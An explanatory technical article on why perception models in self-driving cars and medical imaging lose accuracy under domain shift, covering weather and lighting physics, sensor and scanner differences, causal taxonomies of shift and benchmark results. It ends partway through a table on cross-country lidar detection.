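# Why perception models fail outside their training data: weather, sensors, scanners and anatomy in driving and medical imaging

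## What is domain mismatch, and why do cars and hospitals both face it?

A perception model turns a sensor's output into a description of what it sensed, such as boxes around the cars and pedestrians in a street scene, the outline of a tumour in a scan, or the probability that an X-ray shows pneumonia. Nearly all are now neural networks trained on large collections of images that people have labelled. Domain mismatch, which much of the literature calls domain shift, is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. It affects both self-driving cars and hospitals, and it usually lowers accuracy.

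Nightfall is enough to cause domain mismatch on the road. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K, then ran them unchanged on fog, rain, snow and night images from a second dataset, ACDC. The best of the five, YOLO11m, scored 0.68 on clear days and 0.32 at night, on a scale where 1 is perfect. All five lost between 50% and 63% of their score at night, and almost nothing in fog. Some of the night loss may come from the change of dataset and not from the dark. In *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Xu (2025) avoided that problem by training and testing only on BDD100K, and kept the training set at 40,000 images. A detector trained only on day images scored 31.8% at night. Replacing 5,000 of those images with night images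 raised the score to 41.9%, and using equal numbers of day and night images raised it to 45.5%.

A change of scanner can similarly make medical imaging models less accurate. Srisermphoak, Amornphimoltham and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation*, used images of the same breast cancer tissue from two scanners, one made by Aperio and one by Hamamatsu. They trained networks to grade the tissue on the Aperio scans and tested them on the Hamamatsu scans. On one of the three grades, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) was 0.14 for a network working from colour images and 0.45 for the same network working from greyscale versions. When training and test images came from a single source, the best greyscale versions scored about the same as colour, so differences in how the scanners render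 colour probably explain much of the gap. The test set had only 120 images, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Losses in medicine are often smaller than this. *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Musa, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) found drops of 10–25% on unseen patient populations across 50 studies, though few of those studies used standardised external test sets.

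### Sensors, tasks and scores

A camera records incoming light, so its output depends on the sun, street lamps or headlamps. Lidar times reflected laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. Radar measures distance with radio waves and gives a coarser picture than lidar, but it measures speed directly.

In an X-ray image, dense tissue casts a shadow because it blocks more of the beam. Computed tomography (CT) takes X-ray measurements from many angles and computes cross-sections from them. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio pulses to map signals from hydrogen in the body. The grey values of an ordinary MRI scan have no fixed unit. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) builds cross-sections, most often of the retina, from reflected near-infrared light. In pathology, a laboratory cuts tissue into thin slices and stains them, and a scanner photographs the whole glass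 slide at high magnification.

Most models in both fields do one of three tasks. Classification gives one answer for a whole image, detection draws a box around each object, and segmentation assigns every pixel to a class.

Researchers score segmentation by comparing the predicted region with the true region. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Dice is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. Suppose a lesion covers 100 pixels and a model marks 80, of which 60 lie on the lesion. Together the regions cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so IoU is 60/120 = 0.50, while Dice is (2 × 60)/(100 + 80) = 0.67. Dice is higher than IoU unless the overlap is perfect or absent, so a Dice score from a hospital paper is not directly comparable with an IoU from a driving paper. Driving papers usually report mIoU,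 the mean of the IoU over all classes.

A detector attaches a confidence to each box it predicts. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a true box passes a threshold, often 0.5. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall (the share of real objects found) but tends to lower precision (the share of boxes that are correct). Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. In the test by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m's night score of 0.32 is the mean of 0.65 for cars, 0.42 for people, 0.14 for buses and 0.06 for trucks, although the night images contained 2,000 cars and only 22 trucks.

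Classifiers are usually scored by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) uses it as the main measure because it needs no decision threshold, so results can be compared between datasets with different proportions of disease. A clinic does need a threshold, though, and a good AUC doesn't show that the old threshold still suits the new images. AUC can also differ by machine. In *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, a study of the UK screening programme, one algorithm had an AUC of 0.62 on Philips mammograms and 0.68 on GE ones, while another scored 0.68 on both. The two sets of mammograms presumably came from different women, so the machine may not account for the whole gap.

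### How the joint distribution can change

Write x for an image and y for its label. The training data are a sample from a source distribution p_S(x, y), and the images in use come from a target distribution p_T(x, y). Training adjusts the network until its average error on the source sample is low. The usual expectation that it will then do well on new images holds only if those images come from the same distribution. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

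p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y given x) = p(y) · p(x given y)

Any of these factors can cause a mismatch. The simplest cases each have a name in the general machine-learning literature, and Xu describes three of them.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y given x) stays the same. For example, dark images may be more common than in the training set, or a hospital may begin to receive sharper scans, but a given image would still get the same label.

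In label shift, the frequency of each class, p(y), changes while its appearance stays the same. The ACDC images used by Mahin and colleagues contain about eight trucks per ten images in fog and fewer than one per twenty at night. In medicine, the equivalent is a change in how common a disease is. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where half of the patients are ill, 90% of its alarms are correct. In a screening programme where one person in a hundred is ill, only about 8% of its alarms are correct, although neither the classifier nor the look of the disease has changed.

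In concept shift, p(y given x) changes, so the same image would get a different label. For example, a pickup may be labelled "car" in one driving dataset and "truck" in another. Srisermphoak and colleagues wanted to train on prostate slides from one medical centre and test on slides from another, but they reduced the task to cancer or no cancer because the two centres had annotated their slides differently.

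*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) adds conditional shift, the usual name for a change in p(x given y), where the appearance of a class changes.

Real mismatches seldom fit just one definition. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, lists different scanners as a common cause of covariate shift. But if the same grey value means healthy tissue on one MRI machine and a lesion on another, p(y given x) has also changed. The formulas have no term for the object being scanned or photographed, so they cannot distinguish a change of machine from a change of patient.

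### A classification by cause

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, fill that gap by adding a third variable, z, for the patient's true anatomy. Nobody observes z directly; the image x is an imperfect measurement of it. The paper sorts mismatches into five types by which part of the process changes. It covers only medicine, so the driving column below extends the scheme by analogy, with z as the real scene around the car.

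| Type | What changes | In medicine | In driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition shift | p(x given z) | Scanner, resolution, contrast, protocol | Another camera, lens or mounting height |
| Population shift | p(z) | Age, sex, diet, ethnicity, genetics | Other road layouts, vehicles and signs |
| Prevalence shift | p(y) | How common a disease is, ratio of cases to controls | How common trucks or cyclists are |
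| Annotation shift | p(y given x) | Annotation policy, annotators' experience | Rules for what counts as a "truck" |
| Manifestation shift | p(z given y) | How a disease shows itself in the anatomy | What an ambulance looks like in another country |

The scheme also depends on whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. An outline that a radiologist draws on a scan would have been different, so they call predicting it a causal task. A biopsy result would have been the same, because the disease came first and shaped the image, so they call predicting it an anticausal task. They assign population and annotation shift to causal tasks, prevalence and manifestation shift to anticausal tasks, and acquisition shift to either.

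Acquisition, population and annotation shift apply easily to driving. Prevalence and manifestation shift apply more loosely, because people draw most driving labels on the images, which makes the task causal. Having fewer trucks on the road is therefore strictly a population shift, not a prevalence shift. The distinction matters in practice because the standard correction for prevalence shift, which reweights examples by p_T(y)/p_S(y), assumes that trucks look the same in both domains. That assumption fails when one domain is daytime and the other is night.

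Weather can cause more than one type of mismatch. Fog changes how a pedestrian appears in the image but not the pedestrian, so it acts much like a change of scanner. Snow also covers the lane markings, which changes the scene itself. Night darkens the image and also changes who is on the road.

Some types of shift are harder to correct than others. Castro and colleagues argue that a pure population shift is harmless in principle, because the relation between image and label is the same in both domains. This helps only if the training data already cover the variety in the new population. Annotation shift may require people to relabel the data, and manifestation shift cannot be corrected without strong assumptions about how the disease differs between domains.

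### Why a good fit can rest on the wrong features

Different types of mismatch can also occur together. In an example from Castro and colleagues, a team trains a prostate cancer model on high-quality scans from a 3-tesla research magnet, mostly of younger men, and then plans to use it in clinics with older patients and ordinary 1.5-tesla magnets. The older patients have poorer scans and are also more likely to have cancer, so a network trained on a mixture of scans from both groups may learn that poor image quality is a sign of cancer.

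Ordinary training does not prevent this, because it favours any feature that lowers the average error on the training set, whether that feature is a sign of disease or an accident of how the hospital collected its scans. A held-out test set from the same hospital contains the same accident, so the feature raises the test score too. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term "shortcuts" for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder, more realistic conditions. Hospital images contain many features that make shortcuts possible, including the markers that an imaging device leaves in the picture.

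Networks can learn to recognise the features a scanner leaves in its images. Kushol, Parnianpour and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models*, trained networks to tell from a brain scan whether GE, Philips or Siemens had made the machine. Average accuracy exceeded 98% on three datasets and ranged from 93% to 96% on a fourth. Networks trained to recognise brain diseases on scans from one maker's machines also did substantially worse on scans from another's.

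A network's ability to identify a scanner's maker from a scan does not prove that a disease classifier relies on that information. An experiment on blood-cell images in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) gives stronger evidence. The researchers removed the three directions that best separated the scanners from the numerical features computed by several large pretrained networks, then retrained a simple classifier on what was left. Performance on other scanners rose by up to 0.145 for general-purpose networks, which suggests that their classifiers had relied on scanner-related features. The gain was only 0.01–0.05 for DinoBloom, a network specialised in blood cells. How easily the scanner could be identified also did not explain which networks were most robust to a change of scanner, so scanner features are only part of the explanation.

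Another part is underspecification, meaning that many different solutions fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* gives an idea of how much models can differ. In this study of sarcomas and similar tumours, researchers scanned slides from one hospital on three machines and built classifiers on several pretrained networks. When the training slides came from a Hamamatsu or 3D-Histech scanner and the test slides from an Aperio, four of the networks lost noticeable accuracy, while two others, TITAN and UNI-v2, stayed accurate.

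A mismatch does not always lower a model's scores, because the new images can be easier to classify. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one maker's equipment and tested them on another's, after matching the groups for age and pneumonia rate. Scores fell when the test images came from Philips equipment and rose when they came from IDC equipment.

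### Changing conditions on the road, steps in the hospital

A car can leave a sunny street, enter a tunnel, come out into rain and finish the trip in the dark. Its sensors stay the same, but conditions change within minutes, and the perception model has to handle each change immediately. A hospital's images usually change in steps, when the radiology department replaces a scanner, the manufacturer updates its software, or a new screening contract brings in different patients. Between steps the data may stay fairly stable for months, so staff have time to test a model on local cases before they rely on it. But finding out whether the model was right may take much longer than in driving. A person can check most street images by looking at them, while confirming a diagnosis may take a biopsy, and checking a forecast of cancer risk takes years of follow-up.

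A hospital also knows which machine produced each image, but images from one manufacturer do not always form a single domain. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026) grouped heart ultrasound images from three datasets by manufacturer and found that the GE images did not form one cluster. GE images from one of the datasets, CAMUS, stood apart mainly because CAMUS itself differed from the others. In the brain scans studied by Kushol and colleagues, manufacturer did matter most, but scans from a single manufacturer split further by scanner model. A perception model that works on one GE machine may therefore still need testing on another.

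## What do fog, rain, snow, darkness and glare do to cameras and lidar?

Bad weather and poor light either reduce the light that a sensor receives from objects or add unrelated light. They affect cameras and lidar differently. The light that a camera records crosses the air between an object and the lens once, whereas a lidar pulse has to travel out and back.

### Fog

Fog consists of water droplets, each roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across. They absorb very little visible light, but they scatter it. When light from an object passes through a thin layer of fog of thickness Δs, the droplets turn a fraction βΔs of it away from the camera. The number β, called the extinction coefficient, depends on how many droplets there are and how large they are. The same droplets also turn some daylight towards the camera, which adds βAΔs, where A is the brightness of dense fog. The brightness I therefore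 changes along the path according to

dI/ds = −βI + βA

For an object of brightness J at a distance d from the camera, the solution is

I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

Here t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera directly. Fog dims the object and also adds scattered light over it. As the distance grows, t approaches zero and every pixel approaches A, regardless of what is behind the fog.

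β can be calculated from the visibility. A black object has J = 0, so its contrast against the fog behind it, (A − I)/A, equals t. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance at which this contrast falls to 5%, so exp(−βV) = 0.05 and β = (ln 20)/V, or about 3/V. With a visibility of 100 m, β is about 0.03 per metre. For an object 50 m away, t = exp(−1.5), so about 22% of its light arrives directly.

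Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat (brightness 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1) stands 50 m away in front of a wall (0.5), and the fog has a brightness of 0.9. In clear air the coat and the wall differ by 0.40. In the fog the camera records 0.72 and 0.81, a difference of 0.09. At 100 m the difference would be 0.02, or about five of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image. Software can increase the contrast, but doing so also amplifies the noise.

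The equation applies only when the fog and the daylight are uniform. At night, a car's headlamps light the nearest fog most strongly, so A is highest just in front of the car and falls with distance.

A lidar pulse loses light in both directions, so the share that survives the round trip is t². For an object 50 m away, this is 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5%. Fog droplets scatter the infrared light from car lidars about as strongly as visible light, because both wavelengths are much shorter than the droplets are wide. Even in clear air, the light returning from a surface wider than the beam falls with the square of the distance. With both effects, a lidar that can just detect a surface 200 m away on a clear day would detect it only up to about 48 m away in this fog.

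### Rain and snow

Rain usually holds more water than fog but blocks much less light, because the water is in fewer, larger drops. A drop much larger than the wavelength removes about twice the light that falls on its cross-section. Adding up the drops gives β = 3w/(2r), where w is the volume of water per volume of air and r is the drop radius. Fog with 0.1 g of water per cubic metre and a drop radius of 5 micrometres has a β of 0.03 per metre, as in the example above. Rain with 0.5 g per cubic metre and a drop radius of half a millimetre has a β of 0.0015 per metre. Visibility is then about 2 km, and the rain lets through 86% of a lidar pulse over the round trip to an object 50 m away. Rain therefore does most of its harm through single drops, wet surfaces and water on the sensor.

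A single drop or snowflake can mislead a lidar because of how the device measures distance:

1. The lidar sends out a pulse that lasts a few nanoseconds and starts a clock.
2. Whatever the beam meets sends some light back, and a detector records its strength over time.
3. The electronics look for peaks in this record and turn each arrival time into a distance, which is half the time multiplied by the speed of light.
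4. A snowflake in the beam produces an early peak of its own. Nearby objects return far more light than distant ones, so a flake that covers 1% of the beam at 5 m sends back as much as an equally reflective surface that fills the beam at 50 m.
5. If the device keeps only the strongest peak, the flake may replace the car behind it. If it keeps several, the point cloud contains both.

Falling snow creates false lidar points near the sensor and gaps further away. Spray from other vehicles' tyres can create a denser cloud of false points, which a detector may mistake for a solid object.

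Wet roads impair both cameras and lidar. Dry asphalt is rough and scatters light in all directions, so some of the light from a car's headlamps returns to its camera. A film of water fills the rough texture and acts more like a mirror, so most of the headlamp light reflects forward, away from the camera. In the image, the road looks darker, its painted lines fade, and the lamps of other vehicles reflect off the road as long bright streaks. A lidar pulse may also reflect forward off the water. If none of it returns, the point cloud has a hole where the road should be. If it hits a car and returns by the same route, the lidar places a point along the beam's original direction, below the road.

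A water drop on the lens or windscreen acts as a small lens, bending light from a wide angle into a blurred patch. Falling rain moves between frames, but a drop on the glass may hide the same part of the image for many frames. Wipers help only a camera behind the windscreen, and slush can completely cover a camera or lidar mounted outside.

Snow and rain also change how surfaces look at any distance. Roads, pavements and grass have no characteristic shape, so networks recognise them largely by texture. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, point out that snow-covered pavement is hard to tell from the snow-covered ground beside it, and that wet pavement can look like road. They report that such problems persist even in networks built on DINOv3, a model pretrained on a very large set of web images.

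### Darkness and glare

At night the camera's main problem is a shortage of light. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects N photons on average, its count fluctuates by about √N. With 10,000 photons the noise is 1% of the signal, and with 100 photons it is 10%. Amplifying the signal brightens the image but amplifies the noise equally.

A longer exposure collects more photons, but objects move farther while the shutter is open. If a cyclist crosses 20 m ahead of a camera at 5 m per second, and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the cyclist's image moves by half a pixel during a 2-millisecond exposure. During a 30-millisecond exposure it moves by 7.5 pixels, enough to blur the spokes, the legs and much of the outline.

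Night scenes are also lit unevenly. Headlamps reach only part of the scene, and their light weakens with the square of the distance, so a pedestrian 60 m away receives a quarter as much light as one at 30 m. An unlit parked truck may be almost invisible, while an oncoming car appears mainly as two white discs. A network trained only on daytime images has probably not learned to recognize a car from its lamps alone. Darkness does not weaken lidar, which may even work slightly better without background sunlight.

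Sun glare gives the camera too much light. Each pixel can hold only a limited electric charge, and once it is full, it can't register any more light. The sun and the area around it become uniform white, and processing can't restore the lost detail. Dust and scratches on the windscreen also spread some of the sunlight across the rest of the image, which reduces contrast, as fog does. A shorter exposure preserves detail in the bright areas but loses it to noise in the shadows. Combining a short exposure with a long one keeps more detail in both, although a moving object may appear in two slightly different places.

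When a low sun is in a lidar's field of view, sunlight may also hide weak returns from that direction because it contains the laser's wavelength.

### Why radar copes better

Car radar usually works at about 77 gigahertz, where the wavelength is about 4 mm. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller than that, so they scatter very little of the signal. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so heavy rain weakens the signal and adds unwanted echoes, though the loss is usually modest over the distances that matter to a car.

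Radar's long wavelength also limits its detail. An antenna of width D can separate two directions only if they differ by at least about the wavelength divided by D. For an antenna 10 cm wide, this is 0.04 radians, or about 2 m at a distance of 50 m, roughly a car's width. A lidar beam is perhaps 10 cm wide at that distance. Radar can therefore detect something ahead through fog and measure how fast the gap is closing, but it may merge a pedestrian with the parked car beside them.

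### The ACDC dataset

Physics predicts how the signal weakens, but the accuracy a network loses has to be measured. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) provides 4,006 street images for this purpose, divided almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow, each paired with an image of the same place in normal conditions. Annotators used the normal image to label areas they could not make out in the other, and marked those areas as uncertain. The standard score includes these areas, so a network can lose marks for missing something that a person could not have recognised from the same image.

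DeepLabv2, a segmentation network trained on fair-weather images from the Cityscapes dataset, scored 65.1% mIoU on Cityscapes but 38.0% on ACDC, which includes bad weather and night images. HRNet, a newer network, scored much higher on Cityscapes, at 80.4%, but slightly lower on ACDC, at 35.3%, and only 20.6% on the night images. When trained on both datasets, HRNet scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, so its earlier failure came mostly from the training data, not from a limit in the network or the images.

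The dataset paper also reports results for another network, DeepLabv3+, with a separate copy trained for each condition. The errors by class fit the physics fairly well. People, riders and bicycles were hardest to segment in fog, probably because they are small and often far away. Roads and pavements were hardest in snow, which makes them look alike. Buildings, vegetation, traffic signs and sky were hardest at night, when little light falls on them. Some of the night errors lay in areas that the annotators had marked as uncertain. Perfectly identifying these areas would have raised the night score from 59.2% to 67.1% on a version of the metric that gives credit for marking them as unknown. In rain, the gain would have been only 1.5 points.

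Scores have risen a lot since then, even for networks that never train on ACDC images. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes a network trained only on Cityscapes that scores 83.7% in fog, 75.3% in snow and 57.9% at night. RobustNet, a 2021 method, scores 64.3%, 49.8% and 24.3% in the same comparison. HRNet, which was trained on ACDC, scored 74.7% in fog and 65.3% at night in 2021, so the new network does better in fog but worse at night, though the two papers may have used different parts of the dataset.

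Recent progress at night has been slow. The new network improves on FADA, a method from 2024, by 3.5 points in fog and 0.5 at night. Both build on large pretrained models. The new one uses CLIP and DINOv2, whose huge training sets presumably include some night and snow scenes. A network described as "trained only on Cityscapes" may therefore have learned from more than fair-weather images. Networks without such pretraining may do much worse.

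### Is fog really harmless to object detectors?

In the ACDC test by Mahin and colleagues, fog seemed to do almost no damage. The five detectors lost 0–3% of their clear-day scores in fog, compared with 16–24% in snow, 19–35% in rain and 50–63% at night. DETR, which scored only 0.28 on clear days, lost the most in every condition. Among the other four, the largest losses were 29% in rain and 58% at night.

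The table gives the average precision of YOLO11m, the best of the five, with the number of labelled objects in brackets.

| Class | Clear (BDD100K) | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.83 (39,711) | 0.83 (2,134) | 0.78 (7,197) | 0.84 (2,371) | 0.65 (2,000) |
| People | 0.64 (4,242) | 0.57 (238) | 0.49 (1,826) | 0.58 (778) | 0.42 (829) |
| Trucks | 0.63 (2,205) | 0.66 (401) | 0.50 (553) | 0.39 (173) | 0.06 (22) |
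| Buses | 0.62 (754) | 0.69 (23) | 0.30 (200) | 0.26 (68) | 0.14 (57) |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

In fog, the mean score rose slightly, from 0.682 to 0.688, and the study counts any gain as a loss of zero. But the detector's score for people fell by 10%. Higher scores for trucks and buses offset this drop, and the mean gave the 23 buses as much weight as the 238 people.

A more serious problem is that the roads and cameras changed along with the weather. BDD100K shows American roads, while ACDC shows Swiss ones. The researchers did not test the detectors on clear-weather ACDC images, so nobody knows how they would have scored on those. If YOLO11m would have scored 0.75, its score fell 8% in fog and 58% at night. If it would have scored 0.60, its score rose 15% in fog and fell 47% at night.

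Early results on ACDC suggest that a change of dataset can matter this much. A DeepLabv3+ network trained on ACDC's night images scored 58.5% mIoU in fog, while the same network trained on Cityscapes daytime images scored 45.7%. Night images are hardly better preparation for fog than daytime images, so the higher score probably came from training on the same camera and the same kind of roads. A later release of ACDC added labels to 1,503 of the clear partner images, which would let researchers measure the missing baseline.

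The effect also depends on how dense the fog is. When visibility is 1 km, 86% of the light from an object 50 m away arrives directly, and the image hardly changes. A low average loss across a set of foggy images is therefore a poor guide to the loss in fog with a visibility of 100 m.

Some of the class results rest on very few objects. YOLO11m's score for trucks fell by 91% at night, but there were only 22 trucks. It found five, and finding one more would have raised its recall by 4.5 percentage points. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025), which also tests detectors on ACDC, notes that the night images set aside for validation contain no buses. Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rain images, although ACDC has only about 1,000, so their rain results need particular caution.

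The night losses for cars and people are much more reliable because they are based on many more objects. All five detectors lost 22–34% on cars and 35–49% on people. For people, YOLO11m's recall fell from 0.55 on clear days to 0.36 at night, while its precision barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.74, so the main problem was missed people rather than false alarms. The change of dataset may account for part of this loss, but probably not most of it, because cars scored just as well in ACDC's fog and snow as on clear BDD100K days. Xu's experiment, which used only BDD100K, also points to darkness itself.

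### Changing one condition at a time

A simulator can thicken the fog and leave the rest of the street unchanged. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA simulator at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to test five pretrained detectors on a stop sign. A simulated car approaches the sign at 30 miles per hour, and the detectors' mean confidence has to reach 0.75 while the car can still stop comfortably. The researchers combined three settings each for cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction in front of the sign, which made 972 scenarios.

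Fog and low light did the most harm. The confidence of YOLOv8, one of the five detectors, fell as the fog thickened, whether or not the sign was partly hidden. This is good evidence that fog harms detection, but the size of the effect may differ on real roads because the CARLA simulator sets fog density as a percentage, not as a visibility in metres, and because the detectors were trained on ordinary photographs, so the simulated images already differed from their training data. A small number of drives with a real car also showed losses.

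Rain can make driving harder even when a detector works perfectly, because a car needs more room to stop. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the stopping distance from the speed s in kilometres per hour, the reaction time r in seconds and the friction coefficient f:

stopping distance in metres = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

At 30 miles per hour and with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 m to stop on dry asphalt (friction coefficient f = 0.75) and 51 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). The detector therefore has to recognise a sign from about twice as far away on the wet road.

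Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, studied driving instead of object detection. They trained networks to control a car directly from camera images in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. They trained each network in fixed conditions, such as rural roads on dry summer days with only cars around, then tested it with one or more of five factors changed: road type, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. Each test consisted of 100 episodes of up to 200 steps at 30 frames per second, or less than seven seconds per episode. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that the network's steering determined what the camera saw next, so small errors could build up.

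Going from day to night reduced performance by 31% on average, as did going from rural to urban roads. Changing the other road users from cars to animals reduced it by 10%, and going from dry weather to rain reduced it by 7%. The small loss in rain is consistent with the object detectors' larger losses, because keeping a car on the road for a few seconds depends mainly on the road's layout, which moderate rain leaves visible, while a detector also has to find small and distant objects.

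The 31% drop for darkness is much less reliable than it looks. Going from night to day lowered performance by 67%, more than twice as much as going from day to night. Going from summer to autumn lowered it by 10% and from summer to spring by 15%, but going from autumn to spring lowered it by 85%. Differences in foliage and light can hardly explain such a jump. VISTA's scenes come from recorded drives, so a change of season presumably also means a different drive on a different road. The network that the paper describes as trained in autumn also learned from just one drive, so the 85% may reflect poor training more than the season.

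The drop in success rate also varied greatly between networks. A plain convolutional network fell from 100% success in its training conditions to 41% on average after a single change. A network that used features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained vision-language model, still succeeded in 92% of night tests after training on rural summer days, but it took more than two seconds per image, far too slow for a moving car. The same network did better in cities at night (85%) than in cities by day (61%), which is hard to explain if darkness and urban roads each simply make driving harder. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lights may bring out useful edges at night, but differences between the recorded drives could also be responsible.

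## What breaks when the sensors are changed or the car is driven elsewhere?

Even in clear daylight, a perception model can fail if the car carries different sensors from those that recorded its training data, or if it drives in a different country. The failures are easiest to see in 3D detection, where a network has to draw a box around each vehicle with the right position and size in metres, facing the right direction. A box that looks fine in the image may be several metres from the vehicle's true position.

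### Lidar beams and where they land

A typical car lidar spins a column of lasers, each pointing up or down at a fixed angle. Each laser traces one line of points across the scene with every turn. The angle between neighbouring beams therefore determines how many lines cross an object.

*LiDAR Distillation* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2022) lists the lidar layouts behind three widely used datasets, including KITTI and nuScenes. KITTI's lidar spreads 64 beams over 26.8°, about 0.4° apart, and the nuScenes lidar spreads 32 beams over 40°, about 1.3° apart. A car 1.5 m tall and 30 m away spans 1.5/30 = 0.05 radians, or about 2.9°, so about seven of KITTI's lines cross it but only about two of the nuScenes lines. KITTI's lidar would put two lines on the same car at nearly 100 m, so when a detector trained on KITTI is used on nuScenes data, nearby cars look as sparse as distant cars did in training.

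The number of beams alone can be misleading. Waymo's main lidar has 64 beams over 20°, while the nuScenes lidar has 32 beams over twice that angle, making them only as dense as 16 beams over 20°. The scan pattern matters too. Two stacked 32-beam lidars produce 64 lines, but the second lidar adds little detail if the lines nearly coincide in pairs.

A lidar's mounting height changes where its beams land. On a flat road, a beam pointing 5° downwards reaches the ground about 21 m away from a height of 1.8 m, and 34 m away from 3 m up on a lorry. Raising the lidar also makes every car appear lower relative to it. Software can correct for this by shifting the coordinates so that the road is always at height zero, but it can't supply surfaces that the beams no longer reach. From a bumper, the beams reach the side of a car but not its roof, and the nearest car blocks the ones behind it.

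To measure the effect of sparser scans, Wei and colleagues trained PointPillars, a common 3D detector, on KITTI's full scans and then deleted beams from the test scans, keeping the streets, cars and labels the same. Its average precision for cars was 65.9 with 32 beams and 47.5 with 16. It fell to 38.8 when they also deleted half of the points from the remaining 16 beams.

### Judging distance from a single image

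A lidar measures distance, but a single camera has to infer it, partly from how large things look. An object of height H at distance D appears h pixels tall, where

h = f·H/D

and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a car 1.5 m tall and 30 m away is 50 pixels tall. With f = 1,250, it is 62.5 pixels tall. A model trained only at f = 1,000 has learned that a car of that height is 1,000 × 1.5/62.5 = 24 m away, so it places the car 6 m too close. The reverse change is more dangerous. A model trained at f = 1,250 and used at f = 1,000 places the same car at 37.5 m.

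The point where an object touches the road is another clue to its distance. On a flat road, a point y pixels below the horizon is f·c/y away, where c is the camera's height. For a camera 1.5 m up with f = 1,000, a tyre 30 m away touches the road 50 pixels below the horizon. If the camera is 2 m up, that point is 67 pixels below the horizon, and a model that relies on the old height estimates the distance as 22.5 m. Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CoIn3D*, describe this as overfitting to how quickly the road's distance changes from one image row to the next.

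Pitch, the camera's tilt up or down, causes errors that grow with distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a tilt of 1° moves the image by about 17 pixels. If braking tips the camera down by 1° and the model doesn't correct for it, the tyre at 30 m seems to be at 46 m. If the camera tips up by the same amount, the tyre seems to be at 22 m. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), a thesis on detection from one camera, lists unknown or noisy camera positions and angles among the problems that current detectors can't handle.

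Cameras also remove noise, sharpen edges, balance colours and compress the range of brightness before a network receives the image, and each manufacturer does this differently. Two cameras with identical lenses can therefore produce different pictures of the same street. These differences are harder to correct than a difference in focal length because no single number describes them.

*Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of camera geometry by replaying identical drives in the CARLA simulator with 14 camera rigs, on vehicles ranging from a sports car to a fire engine. The rigs differed in the number, position, direction and field of view of their cameras. The researchers trained four 3D detectors on one rig at a time and tested them on the others. Three of the four failed almost completely on unfamiliar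 fields of view. That fits the focal-length calculation, since in images 1,280 pixels wide, widening the view from 65° to 90° shortens the focal length from about 1,000 to 640 pixels. The detectors failed even though they had the correct position and focal length of each camera, which they use to link the images to 3D space.

Bader and colleagues also devised a measure of how much two rigs differ, fitted it to the observed losses, and concluded that camera position matters most. Their results support this for only one detector, PETR. The fitted weights multiply quantities in different units, so the largest weight may not indicate the largest effect. For another detector, BEVDet, removing field of view from the measure cut its correlation with the losses from 0.72 to 0.33, while removing position made almost no difference. All the detectors were weak even on the rigs they had trained on, averaging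 only 0.09–0.16 mAP, so the exact percentage losses should be read with some caution.

### Train in Germany, test in the USA

The best-known test of detectors in another country is *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). Wang, Chen and colleagues converted five datasets to a common format and trained a lidar detector, PointRCNN, on each. The table shows how well the detector trained on German data found cars elsewhere. The scores are average precision for cars up to 70 m away, including partly hidden ones. A box counts as correct only if its 3D IoU with the true box exceeds 0.7.

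| Test dataset | Where recorded | Mean car length × width × height (m) | Trained on KITTI | KITTI training, corrected for car size | Trained on the test dataset's own training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | 3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53 | 66.7 | – | 66.7 |
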